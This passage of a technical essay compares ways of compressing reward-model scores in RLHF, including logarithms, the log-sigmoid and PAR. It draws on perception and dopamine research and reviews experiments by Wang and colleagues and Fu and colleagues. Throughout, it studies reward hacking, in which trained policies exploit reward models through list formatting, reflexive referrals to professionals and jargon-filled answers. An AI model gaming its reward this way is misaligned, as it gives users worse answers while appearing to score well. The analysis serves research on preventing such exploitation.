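The choice of reference therefore also sets the strength of compression, and Wang and colleagues tune it. For harmlessness, they used variations on "I can't answer that" as the reference. For helpfulness, they estimated the 85th percentile of the starting policy's scores on each prompt, using 64 sampled responses per prompt to build the estimator. When they trained one model for both goals, they lowered the helpfulness reference to the 75th percentile. The reference score also comes from the reward model, so it can be wrong. If the model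 scores the reference two points too high, every other response to that prompt will be two points too low relative to it.

### Errors just above zero

A logarithm gives equal weight to equal ratios, so a step from 0.01 to 0.1 counts as much as a step from 10 to 100. But on the Bradley–Terry scale, the first step is a lead of 0.09 points, which means that people would prefer the higher-scoring response about 52% of the time, while the second is a lead of 90 points, which makes them practically certain to prefer it.

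The slope of ln r is 1/r, so the logarithm magnifies small errors when r is below 1. Suppose the reward model's scores can be off by up to 0.05 in either direction. The log reward of a response that should score 10 then falls within a range 0.01 wide. For a response that should score 0.1, the range is 1.10 wide, 110 times as large. If the zero is set just below the worst responses, meaningless differences in their scores will strongly affect training.

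GRPO's normalisation doesn't remove this effect. Suppose three responses score 0.01, 5 and 6, so that people would prefer the best to the second 73% of the time. With raw scores, the best response's advantage exceeds the second's by 0.38. Taking logarithms of the scores first shrinks this gap to 0.06, because the near-zero score then accounts for most of the group's spread.

Log(1 + r) largely fixes the problem around zero. The step from 0.01 to 0.1 then adds 0.09, compared with 2.22 for the step from 10 to 100. But it moves the steep part of the curve to −1, so a reward model that scores many responses just above −1 would have the same problem there.

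### Fechner's threshold and rewards with a true zero

Fechner's law, S = k ln(I/I₀), avoids these difficulties because the stimulus has a real zero, such as complete darkness or silence. Experimenters can also measure the threshold I₀, for instance as the faintest light that a person detects half the time. The threshold varies between people and conditions, but experimenters aren't free to choose it. Changing the unit of intensity multiplies I and I₀ by the same number, so S stays the same.

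The sensation S has a more arbitrary origin than the stimulus intensity I. Thurstone thought Fechner's law would be easier to accept if S meant distance along a psychological scale from an "arbitrary but specified origin". A reward-model score is more like S than like I, so taking its logarithm is like taking the logarithm of a sensation.

Decibels have the same problem. They are logarithmic, and their zero depends on a reference pressure. Engineers usually measure sound in air against 20 micropascals and sound in water against 1 micropascal, so a given pressure reads 26 decibels higher on the underwater scale. Readings of 10 and 20 decibels on the air scale become 36 and 46. The difference is still 10 decibels, but the ratio falls from 2 to 1.3, so the difference between the logarithms of the two readings would depend on the choice of reference pressure.

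Perception researchers also adjust the logarithm at low intensities, where Weber's law fails. Zhou and colleagues use a formula in which sensitivity to a stimulus s is w/(s + d) when the exponent is one. If the noise is constant, integrating this sensitivity from zero gives a response of w · ln(1 + s/d), up to a constant factor. This has the same shape as log(1 + r/s), where r is the reward and s is now the scale, corresponding to d. But Zhou and colleagues fit d to measurements of how well people tell faint stimuli apart, whereas a designer who writes log(1 + r) sets the scale to 1 without any such measurement.

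Some rewards, such as running time, do have a true zero and a meaningful unit. A program that takes 2 seconds takes twice as long as one that takes 1 second, and the natural logarithms of their times differ by 0.69 whether time is measured in seconds or milliseconds. A program's speedup also suits a logarithm well because it is a ratio and has no unit. Doubling the speed gives a reward of +0.69, and halving it gives −0.69.

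Reward models trained on labels for single responses are an intermediate case. Wang and colleagues note that if people mark each response as good or bad, the natural score is the log-odds that the response is good. Zero then means an even chance, and the designer can't move it without changing the predictions. But the score is still a logarithm, and is negative for every response that people would more often call bad.

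Money also has a true zero, which is why Bernoulli could take the logarithm of a person's wealth. Profit can be negative, so a trading agent rewarded with log profit would have no defined reward for a loss. Rewarding it with log(1 + profit/s) instead would require its designer to choose s, and the reward would still be undefined for losses of s or more.

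## How brains scale reward, and why a training reward is not perceived

Brains compress rewards as well as light and sound. Dopamine neurons in the midbrain fire more when a reward is better than expected and less when it is worse. Neuroscientists call the difference between the actual and expected reward the reward prediction error, and it closely resembles the error δ in temporal-difference learning. These neurons are a closer precedent for scaling rewards than the senses are, but recordings from monkeys and mice don't show one fixed logarithm.

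### The value of juice to two monkeys

Stauffer, Lak and Schultz (2014), in *Dopamine Reward Prediction Error Responses Reflect Marginal Utility*, trained two rhesus monkeys to choose between a safe amount of juice and a gamble with two equally likely amounts. They measured a gamble's worth to a monkey by finding the safe amount that the monkey chose as often as the gamble. On one day, a gamble between 0.1 and 1.2 ml was worth 0.76 ml, more than its average of 0.65 ml. If the monkey had valued juice by the logarithm of its volume, the gamble would have been worth 0.35 ml.

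Stauffer and colleagues repeated this with smaller and smaller intervals to draw each monkey's utility curve, which gives the subjective value of every amount from 0.1 to 1.2 ml. Both curves became steeper over the low volumes, then straightened, and flattened only at high volumes.

The researchers then recorded 83 dopamine neurons while the monkeys received gambles without having to choose. In each of three gambles, the larger amount exceeded the average by 0.15 ml. The last column shows how strongly the neurons responded to that amount, as a standardised difference from their baseline activity.

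| Possible amounts | Increase over the average | Increase in the logarithm | Dopamine response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 or 0.4 ml | 0.15 ml | 0.47 | 0.7 |
| 0.5 or 0.8 ml | 0.15 ml | 0.21 | 1.4 |
| 0.9 or 1.2 ml | 0.15 ml | 0.13 | 0.6 |

The neurons responded most strongly to the second gamble, where the utility curves were steepest, whereas a logarithm predicts the strongest response to the first. When the smaller amount arrived, the drop in firing did not reliably follow utility, possibly because dopamine neurons fire slowly at rest, so their firing can drop only slightly.

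### Responses that adjust to the expected range

*Adaptive Coding of Reward Value by Dopamine Neurons* (Tobler, Fiorillo and Schultz, 2005) describes an earlier experiment in which one macaque saw three pictures. Each picture meant an even chance of nothing or a set amount of juice, which was 0.05, 0.15 or 0.5 ml depending on the picture. When juice arrived, the neurons responded almost identically to all three amounts, although the largest was ten times the smallest. Without the pictures, most of them responded more strongly to 0.5 ml than to 0.05 ml, so they were sensitive to the amount. A second macaque, which received gambles between two amounts of juice, showed a similar adjustment.

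GRPO's normalisation would produce the same pattern. If a response is equally likely to earn 0 or v, the mean and standard deviation are both v/2, so the advantages are +1 and −1 whatever v is. Tobler and colleagues describe their result similarly, as subtracting the expected value and then dividing by a measure of spread. This rescaling is linear within each gamble, so it is closer to GRPO or PopArt than to a logarithm.

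Stauffer and colleagues did not find this adjustment in their own neurons. They suggest this may be because their rewards covered a wider range and varied in a more demanding way. In people, *The functional form of value normalization in human reinforcement learning* found that learned values fit range normalisation, which places each reward on a scale from the worst to the best available. In mice, *Region-specific weighting of sensory intensity and reward prediction error by dopamine signals* found that dopamine release increased with the amount of water in all four brain regions recorded, but more weakly in the prefrontal cortex than in the striatum.

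### An efficient code for reward

Schütt, Kim and Ma (2024), in *Reward prediction error neurons implement an efficient code for reward*, asked how a group of neurons should divide up the range of rewards to convey as much information as possible with a limited amount of firing. They assumed that each neuron has an S-shaped response, with a midpoint where it reaches half its maximum. In their solution, the neurons work on a percentile scale:

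F(R) = P(R),

where P(R) is the share of rewards no larger than R. Neurons are therefore more closely spaced, and their responses steeper, where rewards are common. Neurons with high thresholds can also fire more strongly, because they respond to few rewards and so cost little firing overall.

Schütt and colleagues compared this solution with recordings of 39 neurons from five mice, which had received seven amounts of water from 0.1 to 20 µl. On the smooth curve they fitted to those amounts, the step from 0.3 to 0.6 µl covers less than 2% of the percentile scale, the step from 2.5 to 5 µl about 32%, and the step from 10 to 20 µl about 9%. All three steps are doublings, so they would be equal on a logarithmic scale.

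As the theory predicted, the mouse neurons' midpoints covered the range of rewards, and neurons with higher thresholds had stronger maximum responses and shallower slopes. But all the slopes were shallower than predicted, perhaps because the model left out noise in the neurons' inputs. Schütt and colleagues fitted several of the theory's parameters to the same recordings, so the agreement in overall size is weaker evidence for the theory than the agreement in pattern.

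They also used recordings of 40 neurons from two macaques that received 0.2, 0.4 or 0.6 ml of juice. Under one cue, the three amounts were equally common. Under a second, 0.4 ml came 11 times out of 15 and the other amounts twice each. In 31 of the 40 neurons, the response rose more steeply with volume under the second cue, so the extremes had more effect when they were rarer. The theory predicted this for 39 of 40 simulated neurons. Normalising by the standard deviation has a similar effect, giving 0.6 ml an advantage of 1.22 under the first cue and 1.94 under the second. Scaling that adapts to the distribution can therefore amplify a rare high reward.

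Efficient coding gives a logarithmic scale as a special case. Cacioli (2026), in *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations*, summarises the argument for the senses. If an intensity s occurs with a frequency proportional to 1/s, the most informative scale is logarithmic, because the integral of 1/s is ln s. Other distributions give other curves. For normally distributed scores, as those of several open reward models roughly are, the percentile scale is S-shaped and flattens at both ends.

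### Rats that stimulate their own dopamine neurons

Compressed reward signals don't stop animals from pursuing artificial rewards. Trujillo-Pisanty, Conover and colleagues (2020), in *Dopamine neurons do not constitute an obligatory stage*, let rats work for pulses of light that directly activated their dopamine neurons. The rats spent almost all their time obtaining the stimulation when it was strong and took little work, and less time when it was weaker or took more work.

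The review *The Convergence Model of Brain Reward Circuitry* points out that the rewarding effect of this stimulation levels off at pulse rates the dopamine neurons can still follow. The rats' reward signal was therefore bounded as well as compressed. A ceiling prevents stronger stimulation from becoming ever more attractive, but the rats will keep choosing stimulation if its value at the ceiling exceeds that of every alternative. The cap at 10 in the three-response example failed for the same reason.

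Food becomes less rewarding as an animal fills up, which limits how long it will work for more. In *Operant Self-Stimulation of Dopamine Neurons in the Substantia Nigra* (Rossi, Sukharnikova and colleagues, 2013), mice pressed a lever to stimulate their own dopamine neurons, and their pressing did not decline in this way.

### Why senses compress, and whether a reward model needs to

A neuron can fire only so fast, yet the visual system must handle both starlight and daylight, which is more than a million times brighter. *Deficits in context-dependent adaptive coding of reward in schizophrenia* applies the same reasoning to reward. If a neuron had to cover every possible amount of reward at once, it could distinguish only large differences.

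Howard and Shankar (2017), in *Neural scaling laws for an uncertain world*, add that an animal doesn't know in advance which scale will matter. They show that if a fixed number of receptors must each overlap equally with both neighbours, each gap between receptors should be a constant multiple of the previous one, which produces a logarithmic scale. Such a scale can't extend to zero with finitely many receptors, and the visual system avoids this problem by spacing receptors nearly evenly at the centre of gaze. The 1 in log(1 + r) has a similar effect.

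Neither limit applies to a reward model's output. A 32-bit floating-point number can represent values up to about 10³⁸, and a designer can learn the usual scale of the scores by sampling responses from the starting policy. Value networks do have trouble with targets of very different sizes, but PopArt showed that linear rescaling can help.

Noise is another reason for the senses to compress. According to Zhou and colleagues, the variance of a neuron's firing roughly equals its mean at low rates and grows with about the square of the mean at higher ones, so a small difference between two strong stimuli is easily lost. A logarithm evens out noise that grows in proportion to the signal, since a 10% error changes ln s by about 0.1 whether s is 10 or 1,000. Even so, Zhou and colleagues call the physiological evidence for Fechner's logarithm inconclusive after more than a century of searching.

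A reward model normally gives the same response the same score every time. A person who judges a weight a hundred times can average away much of the random error, but scoring a padded answer a hundred times repeats the same overestimate. The most damaging overestimates occur on unfamiliar responses, and a logarithm can't distinguish these from familiar responses with the same score because the score is its only input.

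Senses also respond to ratios because ratios often carry the useful information. White paper reflects several times as much light as black ink in both sunlight and lamplight, even though sunlight is much brighter. Ratios of reward-model scores carry no such information, because preference data don't determine where zero lies on the score scale.

Adapting the scale to recent rewards doesn't correct a bias either. Tobler and colleagues found no dopamine response when juice arrived in the expected amount. Similarly, if all eight responses in a GRPO group contain the same exploit and get the same score, every advantage is zero, so the reward doesn't make the policy less likely to produce the exploit.

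### What a reward does during training

In policy-gradient training, which includes PPO and GRPO, one update works as follows:

1. The policy receives a prompt x and writes a response y.
2. The reward model reads both and produces a score r.
3. The algorithm subtracts a baseline, such as the group's mean score in GRPO, to get the advantage A.
4. The algorithm calculates ∇ log π(y|x), the direction in which the policy's weights must move to make y more likely.
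5. It changes the weights by α · A · ∇ log π(y|x), where α is the learning rate.

The reward determines how much the weights change and whether the change makes the response more or less likely. The policy finishes writing the response before it is scored, and the score doesn't become part of its input. When the next prompt arrives, only the weights are different. Although it is named after a law of perception, the Weber–Fechner rule of Takahashi and colleagues is also a formula for the size of an update.

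A monkey drinks the juice it receives as a reward. *A dopamine mechanism for reward maximization* ties the value of a reward to the benefits it brings the animal, so researchers have to measure that value from the animal's choices. When a policy's reward is log-compressed, all of the compression comes from the designer's formula, because the policy has no separate experience of its score for the logarithm to imitate.

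An idealised version of the update shows what that formula changes. In Milosevic, Kataoka and colleagues (2026), in *The Dually Flat Geometry of Planning as Inference*, it takes the form

π_new(y|x) ∝ π(y|x) · exp(αA).

Suppose α is 0.01, the exploit scores 100 and the good response scores 3. With raw rewards and no division by the standard deviation, one update multiplies the exploit's odds against the good response by 2.6. With log rewards, one update multiplies them by 1.04, so it takes about 28 log-reward updates to match one raw-reward update. Without a KL penalty, the policy still moves in the same direction, and a higher learning rate would cancel the delay.

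GRPO already limits the influence of a single extreme score. If one response in a group of eight outscores seven tied responses, its advantage is √7, or about 2.65, whether it leads by ten points or ten thousand, so taking the logarithm of the scores wouldn't change it.

A trained policy may still contain an estimate of how well it is doing. *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (2026) examined two Qwen models that had learned mathematics through reinforcement learning. The researchers trained a probe, a small network that reads the model's internal activity, to predict how expected success changed during a solution. Its accuracy hardly fell as they removed inputs, so a small set of neurons was enough to make the prediction. They call these "dopamine neurons", but their activity comes from the text of the problem and solution. The training score can affect that activity only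 by changing the model's weights.

### Scores in the prompt

A language model does read its rewards if a designer writes them into the prompt. Song, Moeini and colleagues (*Reward Is Enough*, 2025) showed models their earlier responses with a numerical score for each, and asked them to try again. Responses improved as more scored attempts were added to the prompt, without any change to the weights. Song and colleagues concluded that the models were performing reinforcement learning within the prompt.

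Kwon, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?*, tested whether the scores were responsible for the improvement. They ran Qwen-3.5-9B on two sets of programming problems and a simulated science environment. In different runs, they supplied the true scores, reversed them so that the best attempts had the lowest scores, replaced them with random ones, or left them out. The model did better in every condition than when it saw no earlier attempts. On the programming problems, it did only slightly worse with reversed scores than with true ones.

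In a second test, Kwon and colleagues kept the earlier attempts the same and changed only the scores. True scores beat all the alternatives in only 14 of 360 combinations of model and programming problem. Another 133 improved without needing correct scores, and 213 did not improve. Showing the model earlier attempts mainly made it repeat them. Qwen's new programs matched one of ten earlier attempts 16% of the time when it wasn't shown them and 34% when it was. True scores made it repeat the best attempts somewhat more often and the worst somewhat less, so it did use the scores a little.

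The scores in these programming tests were pass rates between 0 and 1, so they are weak evidence of how a model would respond to a score of 1,000. But several studies have examined how language models represent large numbers. Cacioli gave Llama, Mistral and Qwen models with 7 to 8 billion parameters numbers from 1 to 1,000, and measured the distances between the patterns of internal activity they produced. In all the main layers tested, these distances followed the differences between the numbers' logarithms more closely than the differences between the numbers themselves.

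*Number Representations in LLMs* (2025) also found a compressed number line. In *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (2026), a linear formula recovered the logarithm of a number from Mistral's internal activity almost perfectly on a specially constructed dataset, but much less accurately for numbers in scientific papers.

Cacioli suggests that the frequency of numbers in training text may be enough to produce this compression. In a sample of web text, small numbers were much more common than large ones, in roughly the proportions that efficient coding requires for a logarithmic scale. The models appear to have developed a similar scale without the biological limit on firing rates.

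The internal scale did not reliably determine the models' answers. When Cacioli asked which of two expressions was larger, such as "three dozen" or "twenty-eight", Llama's accuracy rose from 75% to 89% as the ratio between the quantities grew from 1.05 to 3. Mistral's answers depended more on the absolute difference, although its internal scale was also logarithmic. So a designer who puts log scores in a prompt may be compressing numbers that the model already compresses, and neither compression is guaranteed to affect the model's output.

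## Log-sigmoid and sigmoid rewards tested on language models

Researchers who compress reward model scores have mostly used curves that level off rather than the plain logarithm. Much of this work follows Wang and colleagues, who derived their curve, the log-sigmoid, from a training goal.

### Rewarding the chance of beating a reference

Wang and colleagues call a response good if people would prefer it to a reference response to the same prompt. Their ideal policy writes the way the starting policy does when its responses happen to be good. By Bayes' rule, such a policy multiplies each response's starting probability by p(good), the chance that the response is good. An exponent then controls how strongly training favours good responses:

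π(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · p(good)^(1/β).

The best policy under a KL penalty multiplies starting probabilities by exp(u/β), where u is whatever reward the designer supplies. The two formulas agree if u = log p(good). Under the Bradley–Terry model, the chance of beating the reference is the sigmoid of the lead over it, so

u = log σ(r − r_ref),

where r_ref is the reference response's score. Subtracting it also removes the constant that preference data leave open.

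The log-sigmoid is the logarithm of a probability. A probability can't exceed 1, so the reward can't exceed zero, but it has no lower limit. The table compares the log-sigmoid with the signed logarithm, sign(t) · ln(1 + |t|), where t is the lead over the reference.

| Lead over the reference | Chance of beating it | Log-sigmoid | Signed logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 2% | −4.02 | −1.61 |
| −2 | 12% | −2.13 | −1.10 |
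| 0 | 50% | −0.69 | 0 |
| 2 | 88% | −0.13 | 1.10 |
| 4 | 98% | −0.02 | 1.61 |
| 8 | 99.97% | −0.0003 | 2.20 |

When the score is well below the reference, each extra point adds nearly a point of log-sigmoid reward. Above the reference, the log-sigmoid soon flattens, while the signed logarithm keeps rising.

Wang and colleagues consider two responses, one that beats the reference 99% of the time and one that beats it 99.9% of the time. Training on raw scores at β = 1 multiplies the odds of the better response relative to the other by about 10. Training on the log-sigmoid multiplies them by 0.999/0.99, or about 1.01.

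The strength of this protection depends on β. At β = 1, before rescaling, training multiplies the reference response's probability by one half and any exploit's by at most 1, so an exploit's probability can at most double relative to the reference's. In general, the limit on this relative increase is a factor of 2^(1/β), which is 1,024 at β = 0.1 and about 10³⁰ at β = 0.01. In the earlier example with scores of 1, 3 and 100, using the good response as the reference limits the exploit to 0.4% of responses at β = 1, and the average true value rises from 1.80 to 2.46, but at β = 0.1 the exploit makes up 72% of responses.

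### Good on every count

Developers often want a policy to satisfy several reward models at once, for example one for helpfulness and one for harmlessness. They usually add the scores, perhaps with weights, so a very high score from one model can make up for a poor score from another.

In an example from Wang and colleagues, one response beats the reference 90% of the time on each of two properties. A second response beats it 99% of the time on one property but only 45% on the other. Raw Bradley–Terry scores are log-odds, so adding them multiplies the odds. The combined odds are 9 × 9 = 81 for the first response and 99 × 0.82 ≈ 81 for the second, so training on the sum would treat the two responses as equally good.

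Adding log-sigmoid rewards multiplies probabilities instead of odds. The first response gets 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and the second gets 0.99 × 0.45 ≈ 0.45, so at β = 1 training favours the first by a factor of about 1.8. The product is the chance that a response is good on both counts if judgments of the two properties are independent given the prompt and response. That assumption could fail if, for example, a fluent style makes people judge both properties more favourably.

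Compression can also affect best-of-n when rewards are added. An increasing transform of a single score can't change which response ranks highest, but transforming two scores before adding them can. In the example above, the raw sums tie, but with log-sigmoid sums there is a clear winner.

### Helpfulness and harmlessness experiments

Wang and colleagues tested the log-sigmoid on Anthropic's public dataset of human preferences between chatbot responses. They trained one reward model for helpfulness and one for harmlessness, each with 220 million parameters. The policy was a small PaLM 2 model, which they trained with PPO for 20,000 steps at a range of KL coefficients.

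Two judges evaluated the policies. One was a larger reward model trained on the same preference data. For this judge, a response won if it scored above a set percentile of the starting policy's responses, which was the 85th for helpfulness and the 95th for harmlessness. The other was a medium-sized PaLM 2 model, which compared pairs of responses directly. Policies trained on the log-sigmoid beat those trained on raw scores at every KL divergence, on both properties and according to both judges.

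Matching the divergence matters because training methods move the policy different distances. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, PPO typically moves it much further than best-of-n. The transform also changes the distance, so to reach similar divergences on helpfulness, Wang and colleagues used KL coefficients of about 0.02 to 0.14 with the log-sigmoid and 0.09 to 0.29 with raw scores. With the same coefficients, the log-sigmoid policies would have stayed closer to the starting policy, and that alone might have explained some of their apparent advantage.

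At similar divergences, the log-sigmoid policy produced fewer responses with very low scores and fewer with very high ones. Wang and colleagues also counted two known shortcuts. Policies trained on raw helpfulness scores tended to format their answers as lists, and those trained on raw harmlessness scores often told users to consult a doctor, therapist or lawyer. Both shortcuts were much less common with the log-sigmoid, which is good evidence that the transform reduced exploits and didn't just make training smoother. The larger reward model may share some of the smaller one's mistakes, since both were trained on the same data, but this is less of a concern with the PaLM 2 judge.

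When Wang and colleagues combined helpfulness and harmlessness, they counted a response as a win only if it beat the starting policy's median on both. They compared the sum of log-sigmoid rewards with weighted sums of raw scores, trying nine weights and reporting the best. The log-sigmoid sum won more often, both under PPO and under best-of-n with up to 191 samples. It was ahead even where the policy had hardly moved and had little opportunity to exploit the reward models. They attribute this early lead to the "good on every count" effect. At high divergences, the raw-score policies got worse and the gap widened.

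### PAR and its rivals

Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, drop the logarithm and use the sigmoid itself. Their reward, called PAR (Preference As Reward), compares a response with M responses from the starting policy:

PAR = (1/M) · Σ σ(r − r_ref,m).

PAR is the reward model's estimate of how often people would prefer the response over one from the starting policy. It lies between 0 and 1.

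Fu and colleagues argue that a training reward should be bounded, should rise quickly at first and then level off, and should depend on how far the score exceeds a reference rather than on the raw score. The conference abstract of *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* lists only the first two conditions and requires only an upper bound. The log-sigmoid meets this weaker condition because it is bounded above but not below.

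A test of the case for a ceiling used PPO to train Gemma2-2B, a model with about two billion parameters. Another language model, DeepSeek-V3, compared the trained policy's responses with the starting policy's, and the win rate was how often it preferred the trained policy's. With raw rewards, the win rate began to fall once the average score reached about 6. Capping scores at 5 reduced the decline, and raising the KL penalty coefficient from 0.01 to 0.1 also helped. PAR reached about the same average score as the run with the stronger KL penalty but had a higher win rate, so its benefit didn't come only from keeping scores low.

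Fu and colleagues also compared the reward model's predictions with the judge's verdicts. The predicted chance of beating the starting policy followed the actual win rate until the prediction reached about 80%, after which the win rate dropped. A chance of 80% corresponds to a lead of 1.4 points, where the sigmoid still has 64% of its maximum slope. PAR therefore leaves an incentive to raise scores at the point where they become unreliable. This incentive weakens gradually, to less than 3% of its maximum at a lead of five points.

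The main comparison set raw rewards and PAR against seven other methods. Four of these transform the score:

- **Mean and standard deviation:** subtract the running mean of the scores and divide by their running standard deviation.
- **Clipping:** cut off scores more than one running standard deviation from the running mean.
- **Min–max:** rescale scores linearly so that the lowest seen so far becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1.
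- **Log-sigmoid:** use Wang and colleagues' formula, with the estimated 85th percentile as the reference.

The other three methods change the reward model. WARM averages the weights of several reward models, ODIN tries to separate quality from length, and Reg penalises large scores during reward model training. The table shows results on two benchmarks after one pass through the training data. AlpacaEval 2.0 measures the win rate against the starting policy, adjusted for response length, and MT-Bench scores responses out of ten.

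| Training reward | AlpacaEval win rate | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 50.0% | 4.56 |
| Raw score | 0.1% | 1.93 |
| Mean and standard deviation | 0.03% | 1.51 |
| Clipping | 0% | 1.26 |
| ODIN | 0% | 1.36 |
| Reg | 0% | 1.45 |
| Log-sigmoid | 47.6% | 4.82 |
| WARM | 60.7% | 4.73 |
| Min–max | 67.0% | 4.88 |
| PAR | 70.8% | 5.06 |

The policies near 0% were much worse than the starting policy. When asked to compare the price of a trip to the Caribbean with one to Las Vegas, a policy trained on raw rewards praised the Caribbean's beaches and hotels at length but didn't compare any prices. Another, asked for presentation slides on chip design, wrote meaningless sentences full of technical words.

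PAR's lead over min–max is 3.8 points, smaller than the five points that Fu and colleagues give in their summary, and the table doesn't report how much results vary between repeated runs. PAR's advantage is clearer in longer training. When Fu and colleagues trained for a second pass through the data, win rates fell with min–max and WARM but held up with PAR.

Most of the methods that failed had performed well earlier in training. Fu and colleagues also picked the checkpoint with the highest win rate from each run. On AlpacaEval, the best raw-reward checkpoint won 70.5% of comparisons, almost the same as PAR at the end of its run. The best min–max checkpoint won 69.0% and the best log-sigmoid checkpoint 72.2%. Fu and colleagues accept that PAR doesn't improve peak performance. It does lengthen the period in which training can safely stop, which is useful because finding the best checkpoint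 takes a judge more reliable than the reward model, and such judges are usually expensive.

### Whether the ceiling or the curve matters

Min–max scaling is linear at any given moment, yet it performed nearly as well as PAR. This suggests that keeping rewards within fixed limits may matter more than transforming them nonlinearly. The failure of clipping is consistent with this because its limits move. If the mean score is 6 and the standard deviation is 1, the ceiling is 7, but once the policy raises the mean to 7, the ceiling rises to 8, so the policy can keep increasing its reward by raising its scores.

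But min–max doesn't cap exploits either. The highest-scoring response always gets a reward of 1, and an exploit at the top keeps its full proportional lead over other responses. Min–max only changes the size of the rewards relative to the KL penalty. If scores have ranged from −10 to 10, it divides every difference between scores by 20, which has the same effect on the best policy as multiplying β by 20. Each time the policy finds a new highest score, the range widens and the penalty becomes relatively stronger. Min–max may therefore have worked largely as an automatic increase in β.

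The same is partly true of PAR. The sigmoid's slope is never more than 1/4, so an extra point of score counts for at most a quarter as much against the KL penalty as it would without the sigmoid. The run with a KL coefficient of 0.1 is evidence that PAR does more than shrink the reward relative to the penalty, but one coefficient isn't enough to be sure. Wang and colleagues' comparison over a range of divergences is stronger evidence that the shape of the curve can itself help, although they tested a different curve.

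Fu and colleagues found that capping the reward isn't enough to stop a policy from exploiting the reward model. They tried another bounded function of the lead, which rises slowly at first and then steepens. The policy trained on it improved more slowly than with PAR and later began to exploit the reward model. Such a curve gives most of its reward for reaching high scores, where the reward model is least reliable. Several curves that rise quickly and then level off, including the hyperbolic tangent and two steeper sigmoids, performed about equally well, so the exact formula seems to matter little as long as most of the rise comes early.

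Fu and colleagues got better results from all of these curves when they applied them to the difference between a response's score and the scores of reference responses, rather than to the raw score. One reference response per prompt worked about as well as ten. Subtracting the reference score without bounding the result did much worse than PAR, as expected, because subtraction alone doesn't change which policy is best.

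### Two results for the log-sigmoid

The log-sigmoid beat raw rewards at every divergence in Wang and colleagues' experiments. It also did far better than raw rewards in Fu and colleagues' study, where the raw-reward policy lost nearly every comparison. However, the log-sigmoid policy in that study ended below the starting policy on AlpacaEval, though it scored above it on MT-Bench. Its best checkpoint had a win rate of 72.2%, so the log-sigmoid delayed the decline but did not prevent it.

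The strength of the KL penalty is the most likely reason for the difference. Wang and colleagues never went below a coefficient of about 0.02 for helpfulness, while Fu and colleagues' ordinary runs used 0.01 or less. At 0.01, as calculated above, the log-sigmoid's ceiling allows an exploit's odds relative to the reference to grow by a factor of about 10³⁰. The best policy under PAR would also favour exploits at that coefficient, because a gain of 0.5 in reward multiplies a response's odds by e⁵⁰. Neither curve prevents over-optimisation in the limit, so the outcome in these runs depended on how quickly the policy approached that limit before training stopped.

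PAR slows that approach more than the log-sigmoid does. Well above the reference, both curves have a slope of about e^(−lead), where the lead is the score minus the reference. The log-sigmoid's reference is the 85th percentile of the starting policy's scores, while PAR's comes from ordinary samples. If the 85th percentile is two points above a typical response, the log-sigmoid is about e² ≈ 7 times as steep as PAR at high scores. A lower reference would make the log-sigmoid flatten at lower scores.

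The log-sigmoid's lack of a lower bound may also have contributed. A response ten points below the reference gets about −10 under the log-sigmoid and almost exactly 0 under PAR, so a few very bad responses can still produce large updates with the log-sigmoid. Fu and colleagues didn't run tests that would separate these explanations, such as training on the log-sigmoid with a lower reference or a stronger penalty.

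### Collapse, the value network and GRPO

Fu and colleagues distinguish reward hacking, in which the score rises while the win rate falls, from collapse, in which both fall. When they trained Llama3.1-8B with PPO on raw rewards, reward hacking lasted from about step 1,600 to step 2,500, and the policy then collapsed over the next 1,500 steps. Training with PAR remained steady.

A collapsing policy no longer even raises its score, so the cause must lie in the learning process as well as in the reward model. Fu and colleagues point to PPO's value network, or critic, which learns by reducing its squared error. Large rewards lead to large errors and updates in the critic, and its poor predictions then distort the advantages used to train the policy. Bounded rewards limit these effects.

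They support the argument with a bound. If every token's reward, including its share of the KL penalty, lies between −1 and 1, the variance of the return is at most 1/(1 − γ)², where γ is the discount factor. This sets no limit when γ = 1. But if the KL penalty is negligible, the undiscounted return is PAR's final reward, which lies between 0 and 1 and so has a variance of at most 1/4.

The critic's loss was lower and steadier with PAR. This alone is weak evidence, because dividing all rewards by ten would reduce the squared error a hundredfold without making the predictions proportionally more accurate. Comparing algorithms is more informative. Fu and colleagues trained four models on Anthropic's helpfulness data, using GRPO, which has no critic, and A2C (advantage actor–critic), which has a critic but lacks PPO's limits on the size of updates. The percentages below are approximate win rates.

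| Model | A2C, raw | A2C, PAR | GRPO, raw | GRPO, PAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B | Hacking, then collapse to 40% | 74% | Stable | Stable |
| Gemma2-9B | Collapse from 50% to 0% | No collapse, modest improvement | Mild late decline | Mild late decline |
| Llama3.1-8B | Stable | Stable | Fell from 68% to 52% | Ended at 62% |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | Stable, little improvement | Stable, little improvement | 84% | 81% |

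Both collapses happened under A2C with raw rewards, and PAR prevented them, which fits the critic explanation. That explanation can't account for the Llama results, because GRPO has no critic. In those runs the score kept rising as the win rate fell, and PAR reduced the fall in win rate without stopping it. Bounding the reward therefore seems able both to prevent the instability that large rewards cause and to weaken the incentive to exploit the reward model.

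GRPO's normalisation is another reason to expect less from PAR. Suppose three responses lead the reference by 5, 6 and 7 points. On raw scores, their advantages are −1.22, 0 and 1.22. The sigmoid turns these leads into rewards of 0.993, 0.998 and 0.999, but GRPO then divides by the standard deviation of these nearly equal numbers, and the advantages become −1.37, 0.36 and 1.00. The updates are about as large as before, even though the sigmoid is almost flat at these scores. PAR's ceiling restrains a GRPO policy only when the group also contains responses with rewards well below the ceiling.

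PAR had little effect on Qwen3-4B-Base under PPO either. Fu and colleagues suggest that earlier training in reasoning had made this model less sensitive to the reward's shape, but they didn't test this. On Llama3.1-8B, Direct Preference Optimization did better than any form of compression. It uses no reward model and trains the policy directly on pairs of preferred and rejected responses. Its win rate was about 74%, compared with 62% for GRPO with PAR.

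Fu and colleagues acknowledge that they set PAR's ceiling at 1 without exploring alternatives, and that they don't fully understand how fast the reward should rise or level off. The ceiling matters because, with the KL coefficient fixed, doubling PAR's output would have the same effect as halving the KL penalty.

### The nearest test of a logarithm

No published experiment appears to have compared a plain or signed logarithm of reward-model scores with the raw scores at matched KL divergence. The closest is in *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models* (Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues, 2025). They took their curve for transforming rewards from economics, where utility functions often assume that extra consumption matters less to someone who has plenty and matters enormously to someone who has almost nothing.

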